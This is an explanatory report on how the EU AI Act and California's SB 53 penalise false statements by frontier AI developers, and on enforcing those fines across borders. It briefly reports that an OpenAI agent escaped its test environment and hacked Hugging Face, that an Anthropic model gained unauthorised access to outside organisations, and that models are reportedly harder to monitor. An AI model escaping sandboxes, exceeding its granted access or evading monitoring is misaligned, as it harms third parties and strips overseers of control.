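# Cross-border enforcement of penalties for false statements by AI developers

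## What a false-information penalty is, and why borders matter

A false-information penalty is a fine or civil penalty for giving a regulator or the public incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It is separate from any penalty for the conduct the information describes, so a factory owner who misreports emissions to an inspector can owe money for the misreport even if the emissions were legal. Tax, competition and securities authorities have used such penalties for decades. Lawmakers have now extended them to the companies that build the most capable AI models, in the European Union's AI Act and in California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have since largely copied.

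The company and the authority that would fine it are often in different places. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, while the European Commission enforces the AI Act against them from Brussels. An authority can usually take an unpaid fine from a company's bank account within its own borders, but usually not from one abroad. The penalty's effectiveness then depends on what the developer owns in the fining state (the state, or the EU, that imposes the penalty), how much it wants to keep selling there, and whether its home state, where it is based and holds most of its assets, is willing to help.

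### Why the law depends on what developers report

The company that builds an advanced model holds most of the information a regulator would want about it. Outsiders can query a released model, but they cannot see the results of pre-release tests, incidents on the company's own servers, or models that only employees use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies then check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) instead defends mandatory transparency on the ground that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

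The EU depends on developers in much the same way. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models, apply to providers. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, but it will often learn from the developer which model to ask for and what to look for.

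Developers published safety documents before any law required them to. In the findings that open AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A reporting requirement addresses missing reports but does nothing about false ones, and a regulator that relies on a false report may be worse off than one that knows it has no report.

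Penalizing a false report can deter lying when penalizing only the resulting harm would not. Suppose a developer's test turns up a dangerous capability, and admitting it would delay a release at a cost of $20 million. If the law punished only harm, and the chance of harm were 1 in 100, a fine of $1 billion would have an expected cost of $10 million, so hiding the result would be cheaper. A penalty on the statement itself depends instead on the chance that the regulator finds out. If that chance is 1 in 4, a fine of $100 million has an expected cost of $25 million, and honesty becomes cheaper. A border can reverse this by reducing the collectible share of the fine (the part that the fining state could take without the developer's consent). If that share is only a tenth, and the developer pays nothing more, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million and lying is again cheaper. These figures are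 invented, and real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation.

A false statement is also easier to prove than harm. An authority has to compare the statement with the developer's own records, whereas to punish harm it may have to show that a particular model caused a particular injury.

Fear of penalties may lead a company to say as little as it can, or to speak so vaguely that nobody could call its statements false. Lawmakers partly address this by prescribing what a report must contain and, in the American laws, by excusing statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

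### Demands, filings and public statements

A developer may make a false statement when replying to a regulator's demand. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may send a provider a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A lawyer may send the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for it. Because the question is in writing, the regulator can later compare the answer with it. The AI Act also penalises false replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products against EU rules.

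The law fixes the subject and timetable of a mandatory filing, which is not a reply to a specific question. SB 53 places most of its filing duties on frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public-records law. The exemption protects trade secrets, but it also means that journalists and independent researchers, who might have spotted a false figure, will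 not normally see the documents.

Some filings are more routine and carry smaller penalties. Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a statement disclosing their ownership, and false information in it can cost $1,000 a day, according to Clark Hill's *Illinois AI Safety Measures Act frontier AI developers*. A false statement about catastrophic risk can cost the same company up to $1 million for a first violation. New York will charge $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the disclosure filing it requires.

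Public statements reach the widest audience, so they have the most potential fact-checkers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified text of the main SB 53 duties, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework (their written procedures for managing catastrophic risk) and every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The wording doesn't limit the ban to official documents, so a blog post or an interview could plausibly violate it. The AI Act's penalty is harder to apply to such statements because it appears in the same clause as the penalty for ignoring a request for information.

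### Incorrect, incomplete, misleading

The AI Act's provisions on requests and fines use the words "incorrect", "incomplete" and "misleading" without defining them. A hypothetical safety test illustrates the difference. Before releasing a model, a developer asks it 400 questions about making a biological weapon, and it gives useful help on 36. The regulator then asks for the results of every run of the test.

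- The developer replies that the model helped on 6 questions. This is incorrect: the number contradicts the developer's own records.
- The developer reports the 36 accurately but leaves out a second run, in which its testers had first trained the model to stop refusing, and it helped on 290. This is incomplete. Every figure in the reply is right, but the regulator asked for every run and did not get it.
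- The developer sends every run with the right figures, and adds in its summary that "after mitigation" the model helped on none of the 400 questions. That is true as well. The mitigation, however, is a filter that business customers can switch off, which the developer does not mention. This is misleading, because a reasonable reader would conclude that the model on sale is safe.

The incomplete and misleading categories overlap, since leaving something out is one of the most common ways to mislead. A regulator can show that an answer is incomplete by pointing to the wording of its own request, but to show that an answer is misleading it must argue about what a reader would have understood, which gives the developer's lawyers more to dispute. California's ban covers "materially false or misleading" statements and does not mention incomplete ones, so an omission there probably counts only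 if it makes what the developer said misleading.

### The power to make rules and the power to seize property

International lawyers divide a state's authority over people and companies into three powers. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a handbook for judges from the American Society of International Law, defines jurisdiction to prescribe as the ability to make a state's law apply to persons or conduct. It defines jurisdiction to adjudicate as the ability to subject persons or things to the process of the state's courts or administrative tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce as the ability to compel compliance or punish noncompliance.

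Under the American Law Institute's restatement of the law, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a state may make rules for what happens on its territory and for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there. However, its power to enforce those rules stops at the border unless another state consents. Police or inspectors who act abroad without that consent infringe the other state's sovereignty.

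Suppose a developer in Singapore sells access to its model online to customers in France and Germany. It has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. The Commission sends it a request for information, and the developer replies with false test results. The EU has jurisdiction to prescribe because the developer has put its model on the EU market. It also has jurisdiction to adjudicate, so the Commission can open a case, hear the developer's defence and impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. But if the developer refuses to pay, no EU official can take the money from its bank in Singapore.

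A Singapore court could in principle order payment, but under the penal rule, courts do not enforce another state's criminal or regulatory penalties. In *Banco Brasileiro v. Doe* (available on Justia), a New York court called the closely related refusal to collect foreign taxes "an old chestnut".

American authorities face the same limit. The American Society of International Law notes that the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the American court had authority over the parties and the country had the right to make the rule. The society's handbook adds that a state may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on its own soil, even if it could not have heard the original dispute. Collecting a penalty therefore depends more on where the developer keeps its assets than on where it made the false statement.

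### From statement to payment

Between a false statement and a payment there are several steps, and a case can fail at any of them.

1. The developer must have had a duty. Either a law required it to report something, or a law forbade it to speak falsely about the subject. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow: it requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or else a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A company with no duty to report an event cannot file a false report of it, although the ban on false statements still applies to what it chooses to say about catastrophic risk.

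2. The regulator must detect the falsehood. It may compare documents, test the model itself or hear from an employee. SB 53 provides for protected reports by employees, and the confidentiality of the filings makes those reports more important.

3. An authority or court must decide that the developer broke the law, and set the amount. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

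4. The authority must serve the documents, meaning deliver them formally to the developer. In practice this comes up twice, once when the case opens and again when there is a fine to pay. It is simple if the developer has a local office. Otherwise the EU can turn to the authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that a non-EU provider appoints in writing to deal with the authorities on its behalf. Poor service can also give a foreign court another reason to refuse help.

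5. The authority must collect. Many companies simply pay. If the developer does not, the authority can seize whatever it holds in the fining state, or ask a court elsewhere for help and run into the penal rule.

6. If the money stays out of reach, the authority can try other pressure. In serious cases the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer with no assets in the EU may still have many customers there.

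If any of the first three steps fails, the case ends. A company may still pay a penalty that cannot be collected by force, because it wants to keep its access to the market.

### The laws in force in December 2026

Two of the four laws currently apply. The AI Act's duties have covered new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged, as Wilson Sonsini explains. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

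New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed the other act on 6 July 2026. Both acts allow civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

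## The EU AI Act's fines for incorrect information

The AI Act sets two separate fines for false answers, depending on who asked and what the question was about. Under Article 99(5), a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a notified body can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 101(1)(b), a general-purpose AI model provider that gives such information to the Commission can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of that turnover.

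Guides to the Act often mention only the lower fine. They list three levels of penalty, all from Article 99, and give 1% as the fine for false information in general. The summary at the top of DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, for instance, is accurate about that article, but a large model developer that relied on it would think its maximum fine was a third of the actual figure. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101 clearly states the 3% maximum.

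Each EU country writes its own penalty rules within the limits of Article 99, and national authorities apply them. Only the Commission can fine model providers under Article 101. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) complicated this division in July 2026. With some exceptions, it made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. (A system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT, while the model is the trained network underneath.) The AI Office applies the lower fine for a false reply about one of these systems.

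Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office is not a separate legal body. The Commission can therefore question a company about both its chatbot and the model that runs it, and the maximum fine is higher for a lie in answer to a question about the model. Some questions will concern both, and a company that lied in answer to one would have a reason to argue that it was talking about the chatbot, because the maximum fine would be lower.

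The table applies the caps to two invented companies, a small start-up and a large developer.

| Who asks, and about what | Maximum fine | Turnover of €20 million | Turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority or notified body, about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €20 million |
| AI Office, about an AI system it supervises | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €20 million |
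| Commission, about a general-purpose AI model | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €60 million |

### Small firms and careless answers

The cap is normally the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million under Article 101, or €750 million under Article 99(5). Under Article 99, the cap for small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, is the lower figure. The Omnibus extended this exception to "small mid-caps", companies that have grown too large to meet the EU's definition of a medium-sized business. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the change reduced the cap for a false answer to a national authority from €7.5 million to €1 million.

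Article 101 has no such reversal, and the Omnibus did not add one. The start-up in the table could therefore be fined three-quarters of a year's sales for a false answer about its model, but only 1% for a false answer about a product built on it. The Commission would probably stay well below the maximum, because it must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take account of any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. But the start-up would have to rely on the Commission or the Court to keep the fine low, whereas Article 99 would limit it to 1% of sales.

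The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is usually easier to show because it requires no proof of motive. If an employee copies test results from an outdated draft into a reply and nobody checks them, the Commission could fine the company even though it never planned to deceive anyone. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who is responsible for replies, and to put each reply through legal review and accuracy checks. A company that skipped those checks would struggle to argue that it had been careful, but one that did them should escape the fine if its figure was wrong because of a flaw in the test that it could not reasonably have noticed.

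### From the request to the reply

A formal request usually follows informal contact. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and Article 91 also allows a "structured dialogue" before a request. These contacts had mixed results in the year before the Commission could impose fines. In March 2026 an official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even in the training-data summary that the Act requires them to publish, while some smaller providers had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

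Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents that the provider must already have, such as the model's technical documentation, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request. The request must state the fines for a false reply, so a provider cannot easily claim later that it thought the exchange was informal.

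The Act sets no standard deadline for answering a request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules that Article 101(6) required it to adopt, the Commission sets a time limit for each request based on the facts and the interests of those involved. The period starts on the next working day. A provider can ask for more time, but must give reasons and ask before the deadline. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

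The provider, or its authorised representative in the EU, normally replies digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The reply counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. It does not count as received if the file will not open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify, but the sender gets a chance to fix the problem. The signature should help in a later dispute about a false answer, since it links the document to its signatory and makes any changes visible.

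The Commission needs evidence to show that an answer is false, and Article 92 lets it demand access to the model itself. Under the procedural rules, that access can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the source code, the computers that host the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without those logs, a developer that had understated a dangerous ability would find it harder to see which tests the Commission was running and prepare the model for them.

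The AI Office can also get information from insiders. It has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a separate channel for companies that build products on providers' models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer deciding whether to lie may care more about that capacity than about whether the maximum fine is 1% or 3% of turnover.

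### Refusing and lying under a "simple request"

EU competition law has long distinguished between a simple request for information, which a company may ignore, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. The Omnibus brought this distinction into the AI Act for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. When the Office sends a simple request about such a system, it must tell the company that replying is voluntary but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. A company that gives an incorrect or misleading reply can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover.

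The warning in a simple request covers "incorrect or misleading" information but not "incomplete" information. That makes sense, because a company that may withhold everything should be free to withhold a part. But elsewhere the Omnibus applies the fine to incomplete information "in reply to a request" without distinguishing between the two kinds of request. A company that answers only part of a simple request would be wise to say so.

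If the company stays silent, the Office can repeat its questions by decision. It can then impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. Based on turnover, the developer with €2 billion a year would owe up to about €274,000 a day. The Office can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% for disobeying the decision. The cap for a false answer remains €7.5 million or 1%, so on the fines alone, a company with something to hide about a product does better to lie than to refuse. The Office could argue that a false answer also fails to comply with the decision, so the higher cap applies. It is uncertain whether the Court would accept this, since the law sets a specific, lower fine for false answers.

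Article 91 governs requests about general-purpose models and makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for failing to comply and for answering falsely. But the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU.

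A provider that took this title as permission not to reply would be taking a risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the companies as legally obliged to answer. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that too. The wording of Article 101 probably allows the Commission to fine a provider for ignoring the first request, but the provider would argue that the title gave it reason to think the reply was voluntary. A second request removes that defence. A provider that lies in its first reply has no similar excuse, because the request has to warn it about false information.

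Article 101 also lacks a clear power to impose daily penalties on model providers. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the passage on how to set the amount, but it grants only a power to fine. The procedural rules also mention such payments but do not create a power to impose them. A model provider that stalls may therefore face one large fine at the end but no daily penalties before then.

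### From preliminary findings to the Court of Justice

If the Commission suspects that a provider's answer is false, it can investigate without a time limit before opening proceedings. Once it has opened them and reached a provisional view, it sends the provider preliminary findings that set out what it believes the provider did wrong.

The provider then has at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, and the Commission can disregard anything that arrives late. The procedural rules provide for written observations but do not provide for an oral hearing. They also require the observations to be "correct, complete and not misleading", so a provider accused of making a false statement would breach these rules if it made another in its defence.

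The provider can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. The full file normally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share what they read with the provider's own staff. This protects rivals or business customers that supplied evidence, but it also makes the defence harder. If the dispute is about whether a safety test showed 6 failures or 36, the provider's own engineers understand the test best, but they may not be allowed to see some of the evidence. The outside advisers can request a version that the provider may see, but only within a week of receiving access.

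If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision rested on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that ends an investigation by giving a false answer therefore risks having the case reopened until the limitation period expires.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Every step in its investigation, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years from the conduct. If a developer sends a false answer on 1 March 2027 and the Commission does nothing, it loses the power to fine in March 2032. If it sends a follow-up question in 2031, it has until 2036, and further steps could extend that to March 2037 at the latest, unless a court case suspends the time limit. For continuing conduct, the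 five years begin only when the conduct ends. The Commission might argue that a false answer continues until the developer corrects it, but a reply sent on one day looks more like a single act.

After a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Any step that the Commission or a member state takes to enforce payment restarts this period.

The Commission is preparing similar rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It published a draft on 12 October 2026 with the same ten-year limit and planned to adopt it by the end of the year (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

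A provider has two months to challenge the fine in the EU courts, starting with the General Court. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, which means they can raise or lower the Commission's fine as well as cancel an unlawful decision, as they can in ordinary cases. Under the EU treaties, the provider must still pay while the challenge is pending unless the court orders a suspension.

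### Statements that nobody requested

Article 99(5) applies only to information supplied "in reply to a request", according to the current wording in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Article 101(1)(b) allows a fine when a provider failed to comply with an Article 91 request, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It is less clear whether that information must also have been supplied in reply to a request.

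Article 101 can be read broadly to cover incorrect information that the Commission did not request. Article 99(5) includes the words "in reply to a request", but Article 101 does not, and a court might take the omission as deliberate. The Commission could then fine a provider for a false claim in a document that the provider volunteered, or conceivably in a blog post.

The narrow reading, which covers only false information given in reply to a request, seems more likely to prevail. Article 101 lists supplying false information in the same point as failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Article 91 requires each request to mention the fines for false information, which suggests that the legislators had replies in mind. Courts also tend to read penalties strictly when the wording is ambiguous. The European Commission's summary of Article 101 refers to providers that do not properly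 provide *requested* information, although the summary is not legally binding. A court could also adopt a middle reading that covers anything a provider sends to the Commission but not what it tells the public.

The Commission can easily resolve this uncertainty for documents sent to it. If a developer volunteers a safety report during an informal dialogue and the AI Office doubts one of the figures, the Office can ask for the same figure in an Article 91 request. A developer that repeats the false number has clearly supplied false information in reply to a request, while one that gives a different number has shown that its earlier figure was false. Observations on preliminary findings are a harder case because they respond to an accusation rather than a request, but the Commission can follow those up with a formal question too.

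A developer that produces a false document often breaches another duty too. Article 101(1)(a) allows a fine, with the same cap, for infringing any of the Act's relevant provisions. These include the duties to document the model, summarise its training data and, for the most advanced models, report serious incidents. A developer that reports a serious incident but hides half the damage has arguably not reported it, and a training summary with an invented list of sources does not summarise the training data. The Commission can fine the developer in such cases without using the false-information clause, but it has more to prove. It must show that the document falls short of what the duty requires, whereas a false reply is an infringement in itself.

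The same approach can raise the cap for AI systems. A provider that lies about a system in reply to the AI Office faces a fine of up to 1% of turnover. If the lie is in a document that the Act requires, the Office could treat the lie as a breach of that requirement, for which the cap is 3%. This will matter more from December 2027, when the first postponed duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

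Two kinds of statement probably fall outside both routes. One is a public claim that no duty covers, such as an executive's assurance in an interview that a model cannot help to build weapons. The other is an answer that was true when given but no longer is. For example, a developer might truthfully tell the Commission in March that it knows of no break-ins, then discover in May that hackers had been in its systems since February. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 expressly requires the developer to correct its reply. It may still have to report a serious incident, but the Act's definition covers only certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission might never learn of a break-in that caused none of these harms unless it asked again.

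### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The requests mainly concerned safety and copyright.

The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they used cybersecurity and physical protection to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced ones, received extra questions about their special duties under Article 55.

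The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had chosen developers that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Some later accounts, including *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), apply the figure of 30 to the requests as a whole.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said only that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during the summer, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and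 an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

It is also unclear whether any of the requests went to Chinese developers. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a Chinese developer that had published no training-data summary would have met the Commission's criteria for the copyright letters. But the press coverage names no Chinese recipient.

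The replies are not public. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The follow-up may mean that the first answers were inadequate, or only that they raised new questions.

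By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101. This is weak evidence about its willingness to impose one, because it would first have to check the replies, send preliminary findings and wait at least three weeks for a response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was already facing complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

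Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. One obvious reason for doubt is that it excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. A false reply to the Commission could be punishable even if the Act does not cover the incident. Article 91 lets the Commission request the information it needs to assess compliance, which should include the facts that determine whether the Act applies. If the Commission asked when a model went on sale and the developer gave a false date to place the incident outside the Act, the developer could be fined for that answer whether or not the incident broke the law. The developer could still argue that the Commission had no right to ask, but it would be in a stronger position if it had objected before replying.

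## California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

If an executive falsely tells an interviewer that a model cannot help build weapons, the Commission probably cannot fine the company, but California's attorney general might be able to. SB 53 added section 22757.12(e) to the state's Business and Professions Code. That section bans certain false statements regardless of who hears them or whether anyone asked for them.

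The text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, contains two bans. The first applies to every frontier developer, whatever its size. It covers any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that the developer's own models pose, or about what the developer does to manage such risk. The second prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its frontier AI framework, the safety procedures that the law requires it to publish. Neither ban applies to a good-faith statement that was reasonable under the circumstances.

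### What the bans cover

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The developer's work on a frontier model must create a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
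- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

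A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, or about the accuracy of its medical advice, is therefore outside the catastrophic-risk ban, however many people rely on it. Other claims are harder to classify. For example, a developer might say its test agents have never left their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), when one did leave but harmed nobody. The developer would argue that a harmless escape has nothing to do with 50 deaths. The attorney general would reply that the developer uses sandboxes to manage the risk of losing control, so a false claim about them is a false claim about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, since the ban covers statements about managing a risk and doesn't require harm.

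The ban applies only to what a developer claims about its own frontier models. A developer that makes a false claim about a rival's model does not violate it. A start-up that adapts another developer's model and falsely advertises it as harmless probably does not violate it either, because adapting a model usually takes far less computing power than SB 53's threshold for a frontier developer.

For large developers, the framework ban avoids most of the argument about what counts as catastrophic risk. The framework is a public document that must address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release, then claims to have followed the framework for a model that no outsider tested, the attorney general does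 not need to show that the model was dangerous.

The comparison is less useful when the framework is vague. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Fortune (2026) later updated the article to explain that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify what OpenAI called ambiguous language in its framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can word them vaguely enough to allow this kind of defence.

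### Material errors and honest mistakes

SB 53 does not define "materially". In American securities law, a misstatement is generally material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A court applying SB 53 would need to imagine a different reader, perhaps a member of the public or the official who receives the developer's reports. If a model gave useful help on 36 of 400 questions about biological weapons, the misstatement would probably be immaterial to any of these readers if the developer reported 35, and material if it reported 6.

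A developer must meet both conditions of the exception. An executive who announces that a model passed all its safety tests, without having read the results, may sincerely believe the claim, but it would still break the law if a reasonable company would have checked. In practice this is close to the AI Act's standard, under which the Commission can fine a provider for negligence.

The exception is most useful for scientific judgements that turn out to be wrong. A developer might run competent tests, state in March that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and learn in June that an outside researcher has made it do so. The exception should cover the March statement, even though it was false, but would not cover the same statement if the developer repeated it in July. SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, but courts often place that burden on the party that relies on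 an exception, and here the developer also holds the evidence.

Earlier versions of the bill had no such exception. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers added it along with other changes that answered opponents' concerns.

### A $1 million cap, for large developers only

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that breaks either ban. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so deceived customers and rivals cannot.

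SB 53 provides no penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them. A developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about its bioweapons tests would break the law but owe no penalty under it. Lawmakers widened this gap during drafting by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

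The ban may still have some effect on smaller developers. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and no frontier developer of any size may retaliate against them for doing so. The attorney general could also try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, including those that breach other statutes. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial unless a court counts each deceived customer as a separate violation. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, but a small developer would argue that the legislature chose not to penalise small developers.

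Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis. For a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the percentage shrinks as revenue grows. A developer with revenue of $2 billion would have to commit 60 violations before its maximum penalty in California reached the 3% of revenue that the Commission could impose for one false answer.

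It is unclear how a court would count violations. If a developer puts the same false figure in a model report, a blog post and a letter to the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general could plausibly claim three violations. SB 53 also penalises failing to publish or send a "compliant" document. A report with a false figure may not be compliant, so it could draw a second penalty, though a court might not allow both for one document.

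The low cap matters less if the state rarely discovers false statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

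SB 53 preserves some evidence. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. An attorney general who suspects that the redacted part contradicts the published part can demand the full version.

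### Developers outside California

SB 53's definitions do not mention a place of business. A frontier developer is any "person" who has trained a large enough model. The revenue test for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue, and none of the revenue has to come from California. The AI unit of a large Chinese or European group could therefore be a large frontier developer even if the unit earns very little. The committee's analysis named DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, as an example of a frontier model, but it was describing the technology in general and did not apply the computing threshold.

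California cannot enforce its ban against every false statement that covered developers make around the world. The state's courts presume that a California statute does not regulate conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The California Supreme Court explained this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). It is a much smaller obstacle when a developer speaks from California, even to a foreign regulator. For a foreign developer, a court would probably look for a connection between the statement and the state.

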